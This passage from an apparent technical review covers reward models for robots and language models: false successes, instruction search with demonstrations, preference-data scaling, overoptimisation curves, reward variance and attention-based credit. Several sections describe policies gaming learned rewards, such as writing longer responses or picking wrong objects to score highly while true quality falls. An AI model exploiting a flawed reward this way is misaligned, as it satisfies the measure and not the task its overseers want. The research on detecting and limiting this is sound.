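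The two results can both be right, because a correlation depends on how much the models differ. The simulated test ranged from an untrained model to a fully trained one. The later study mostly compared models that were already decent, and this alone can weaken a correlation. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, narrowing the range of accuracy changes a correlation of r to

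r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the new spread of accuracy divided by the old one. With r = 0.83 and u = 0.3, r′ is 0.41. A relationship as strong as the one in simulation would therefore look like the one on the real robot if the models' accuracy varied only 30% as much.

The way the team chose their models probably narrowed the range further. For each source, they picked the data size and training run with the best score on the 250 test attempts, then used the same attempts to calculate the correlation. Some of the chosen models may have scored well by luck.

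Other differences suggest the same conclusion. In the simulated test, the learned reward was the agent's only reward, so its errors mattered more than when the agent also had a human success signal. The 250 attempts came from two policies the team did not train, and π₀ may make different mistakes. The robot results are also noisy. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time will typically score between 49% and 71% in 20 attempts. With only 15 combinations, the data is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.14 to 0.76.

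Offline accuracy identified the worst case, the unadapted Robometer on cup stacking, which was the only combination that did badly on both the video test and the robot. But it was not a reliable way to choose between the better models. For a failed attempt at pouring, the model adapted with simulated failures made predictions similar to the unadapted model's, yet the robot trained with it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 35% with the unadapted model.

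A reward model can also do well on a broad benchmark and still make many errors on a particular task. The smaller RoboReward model predicted rewards for real robots more accurately than most of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested. But when Liang and colleagues used it to train a robot to take a bowl from a crowded dish rack, 45 of the 51 successes it detected were false. It often gave the full reward when the robot had picked up the wrong object. All 18 successes that Robometer detected were real, and the robot trained with it reached a success rate of 85%, compared with 55% for the robot trained with RoboReward.

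### Rewriting the instruction with three demonstrations

Improving the reward model's written instruction can also reduce false successes, without training the model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo2Reward, which uses a few demonstrations to improve that instruction. The reward model is a vision-language model that outputs 1 if the robot has completed the task in an episode and 0 if it hasn't.

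In one simulated task that used the original instruction, a robot had to put a nut on a peg. The rewards from the model rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Demo2Reward starts from three demonstrations in simulation, or ten on a real robot. It cuts each one off at every frame, so a demonstration with 100 frames gives 100 clips, and a person's labels show in which clips the task is complete. A second vision-language model sees some of the clips that the first one judged wrongly and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves the score

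share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

The small weight penalizes false successes far more than missed ones. The search can also get stuck on an instruction that makes the model answer 0 every time, because that instruction already scores 1. The program therefore repeats the search ten times, with 100 proposals each, and keeps the best instruction.

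In a task where the robot puts a can in a container, the original instruction scored 0.749. With it, the reward model accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. The new instruction, which required the can to sit stably in its compartment and the gripper to have let go, scored 1.007. With that instruction, the model accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones.

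Robots trained with the new instructions did better in both simulated benchmarks, even on a square-nut task where the model recognised only 6.7% of finished clips, down from 33.3%. An agent can earn a missed reward on a later attempt, but a false success keeps rewarding the wrong behaviour. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the new instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success test.

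Gumbsch and colleagues also trained agents with RoboReward on four simulated tasks, and none of the agents learned a useful policy. The researchers suggest that RoboReward, which was trained on videos of real robots, did not transfer well to simulated images.

Three demonstrations may be enough because the program only has to choose a paragraph of text, and the vision-language model keeps everything it has learned. Simply showing the model examples did not work as well. When Gumbsch and colleagues put a demonstration in the prompt, the resulting policies got worse. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues gave GPT-4o five scored examples per task, and its accuracy barely changed.

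Gumbsch and colleagues measured false successes on the same clips they used to choose the instruction, so new attempts could produce more. The clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they show unfinished attempts but no dropped cans or wrong objects. The instruction could also stop working if the camera or lighting changes. The team did not vary the number of demonstrations, so it is unknown whether one would have been enough or whether thirty would have made the reward more reliable than three did.

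## Reward models for language models, trained on different amounts of preference data

Reward models for language models learn from judgements by people or AI systems about which of two responses is better. In an early experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Above that, more data helps, but each tenfold increase helps a little less. A language model that trains for too long on a flawed reward can get worse, whereas SECRET's agents only learned slowly.

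### Comparisons instead of episodes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, each token is an action, and the whole response is a trajectory. The source domain is the set of prompts and responses that someone compared. The target domain is the set of prompts the language model trains on and the responses it writes to them, which change as it learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores each finished response, and the language model trains on this score as a replacement reward.

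One comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that response 1 is better:

P = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the response with the better label:

L = −log P(better response)

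Suppose the reward model gives the better response a score of 1.2 and the other 0.2. Then P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. A model that can't distinguish the responses gives both the same score, so P is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693.

Preference datasets are much larger than ReQueST's partly because each comparison gives the reward model one yes-or-no answer, while each ReQueST sketch gives it a value for each of up to 50 moments.

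### Near chance below 2,000 comparisons

Human labels are too expensive for a large study of dataset size, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the true quality of a response, which let them measure exactly how much a policy had improved. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of the rest.

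Reward models of every size had a loss close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other results contradict this.

They also checked whether the small datasets had simply allowed too few training steps.

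| Training data | Loss on test comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.655 |

Repeating the same data barely changed the loss and did not change the true score of the chosen responses, while new comparisons improved both, so the problem was too little data rather than too little training. The experiment with adapted robot rewards had no such control. Even a loss of 0.655 is a modest result, equivalent to giving the better response a probability of about 52%.

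When Gao and colleagues optimised responses against these reward models, more data led to higher true scores and less of the damage described below. For reinforcement learning, they varied the amount of data only for a reward model with 12 million parameters. That is tiny by today's standards, so the threshold of 2,000 is mainly of historical interest.

### When the learned score rises and the true score falls

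The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest learned score. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses to choose from | Chosen response | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
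| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 100 responses to choose from, the search found a bad answer that the reward model scored highly. Results for single questions are erratic, as the last row shows, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. The true score rises and then falls while the learned score keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

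How far it has gone depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new policy's responses. With d as its square root, the average gain in true score closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial benefit and β the damage from optimizing too far. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.15 in best-of-n sampling. The gain peaks at 0.6 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the responses are worse than the starting model's. With a better reward model that had half the β, the gain would peak at 1.2 when d = 4.

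To limit the damage, RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward = learned score − λ × KL divergence

A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy near responses like those in the comparisons, where the reward model has smaller errors. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If the result holds more generally, the penalty can't make up for missing data, and someone still has to decide how far the policy may move.

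Collecting new comparisons during training could help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the true score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

### How far a policy can go on a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about any others. The most a policy can gain from them is therefore the expected quality of the best response among those that fit the prompt, which grows very slowly with their number.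 If a share p of all responses fits any given prompt and K is the KL divergence, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3 and the limit is 3.3σ. With 100,000, they rise to 7.6 and 3.9σ, so ten times the data raises the limit by only a fifth. In the formula, once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, and it risks overoptimisation.

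To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they measured the highest true score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The peaks still grew slowly with M when a third of the labels were wrong.

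The curve is smooth from 600 comparisons upward, with no sign of a threshold at 2,000. The newer reward models probably started with more useful knowledge from pretraining. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so much of the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts.

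These peaks are optimistic, since the team used the true score to decide when to stop. They also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) does train a policy, using different fractions of about 27,000 comparisons. The final language model's helpfulness score fell as the fraction shrank.

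### A plateau at 40,000 comparisons

In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with an existing method, GRM, and with their own, ICRM. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known labels.

| Training comparisons | GRM | ICRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| 10,000 | 64.1% | 64.3% |
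| 40,000 | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 400,000 | 73.2% | 75.7% |

Accuracy stopped improving at 40,000 comparisons, although training length and batch size also differed between the datasets. Average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy in individual categories changes substantially. In earlier results quoted for a plain Bradley–Terry model, going from 40,000 to 400,000 comparisons raised accuracy on safety from 59.9% to 74.7% but lowered it on reasoning from 64.8% to 57.9%.

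ICRM is designed to learn more from each comparison. People usually label whole responses because labelling every step costs far more, but ICRM also scores each partial response. It pushes the scores before and after a token closer together if the token was easy to predict, which spreads the label for the whole response over its parts. With a larger model and additional data, averaging the scores over the last few tokens raised ICRM's accuracy on reasoning from 89.7% to 95.0%, while GRM's rose from 89.0% to 91.2%.

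The advantage in accuracy hardly carried over to trained policies. Zhou and colleagues used the reward models trained on 400,000 comparisons to choose the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, then trained a language model on these pairs. On about 500 test prompts, the policy trained with ICRM won 50.6% of the time and the one trained with GRM 47.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

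### Better comparisons instead of more

If accuracy levels off, the choice of comparisons may matter more than their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on almost all the popular public preference datasets, separately and combined, and none did as well as a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture. On *RewardBench 2*, a later benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1%, ahead of several models with 70 billion.

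Curated data can come from more than one source. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one dataset helped most with safety and another with factual accuracy. Combining the two gave a better average score than either alone for every starting model they tried.

A small, well-chosen set can also be enough to train a policy. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranked prompts by how much preferences varied between possible responses, and kept the top 10%. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The resulting model won 37.0% of its comparisons on a standard test, while a model trained on all the data peaked at 36.5%. The half-point difference is too small to show that the selected tenth was better, but it was at least as good. Ranking the prompts required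 an existing reward model, so the method reduces the need for new labels but still depends on the labels used to train that reward model.

*GFRIEND* (2025) starts from a small dataset and has a model reason through each example several times to produce more varied comparisons. It reports results comparable to those of reward models trained on large datasets. As with Align-RUDDER, outside knowledge takes the place of data, and here it comes from the language model's pretraining.

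### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of the quality of the responses it selects in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the two across 113 reward models.

Benchmark score was a much poorer guide to results in reinforcement learning. When the same language model was trained using PPO with each of 17 reward models, the weakest reward models gave worse results, but those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark all led to similar policies. If this pattern is general, collecting more data to raise a decent reward model's accuracy may bring little benefit. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different starting model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

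Razin and colleagues offer an explanation. Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate model is always best for it, but reinforcement learning also needs enough reward variance. To test this, they trained five reward models on the same prompts. Some of the comparisons used responses from the policy they were about to train, and the others came from an existing dataset.

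| Comparisons using the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained on none of the policy's own responses would score highest on a benchmark built from the dataset, but Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Early in training, some learned rewards improved the policy's true score faster than the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under learned rewards than under the true reward, and could fall.

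Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true score after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated with that gain at −0.28, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because it included a perfectly accurate reward model deliberately built to have low variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so it is unclear from these models alone which mattered more. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

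Another experiment shows the same gap in reward models that write out their judgements. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but training with the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings.

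With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's true rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 late in training. At that point, a policy trained with a version of the judge that had no preference training had reached 542. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than fully trained ones.

The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The true ratings came from another learned model, and when Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different rating model, the results were inconclusive.

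The size of a reward model can matter as well as its accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their reward scores by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. A reward model's tendency to favor longer responses affected the trained policy more than its benchmark scores did.

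### Spreading the score over the tokens

All these reward models give one score at the end of a response, so the policy faces the same credit problem as SECRET's agents. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls its solution Attention Based Credit (ABC). When the reward model scores a finished response, its last layer gives each token an attention weight, αₜ. ABC scales these weights to add up to 1 and pays out part of the score r in those proportions:

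reward for token t = b × αₜ × r, plus (1 − b) × r if t is the last token

Suppose a four-token response scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With b = 1, the rewards are 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. With b = 0.5, they are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 1.1. Either way they add up to 2, so ABC doesn't change which response has the highest total reward.

The paper proves this by treating the extra reward as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the score multiplied by the attention accumulated so far. Unlike SECRET's potential, this one depends on how the response will end, and it isn't zero at the end. The standard theorem therefore doesn't cover it directly, but the best policy stays the same because the total is fixed.

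ABC preserves the best policy under the learned reward. SECRET's agents also receive the true reward, but a policy trained with ABC does not. If too little data leads the reward model to score long-winded answers highest, those answers remain the best ones under ABC, and the policy may reach them sooner.

ABC did speed up learning. With ABC, a small language model learning to write positive film reviews needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the highest reward that ordinary RLHF achieved. In a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55 with ABC and 5.78 with ordinary RLHF. Splitting the score equally among all tokens gave 6.44, so most of the gain in that task came from spreading the reward across tokens rather than from giving more of it to the tokens that mattered. An AI judge preferred the ABC model's responses to the ordinary model's 69% of the time.

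Faster optimisation could also cause overoptimisation earlier. The paper reports no sign that ABC made overoptimisation worse, but it did not study the question fully or test reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons.
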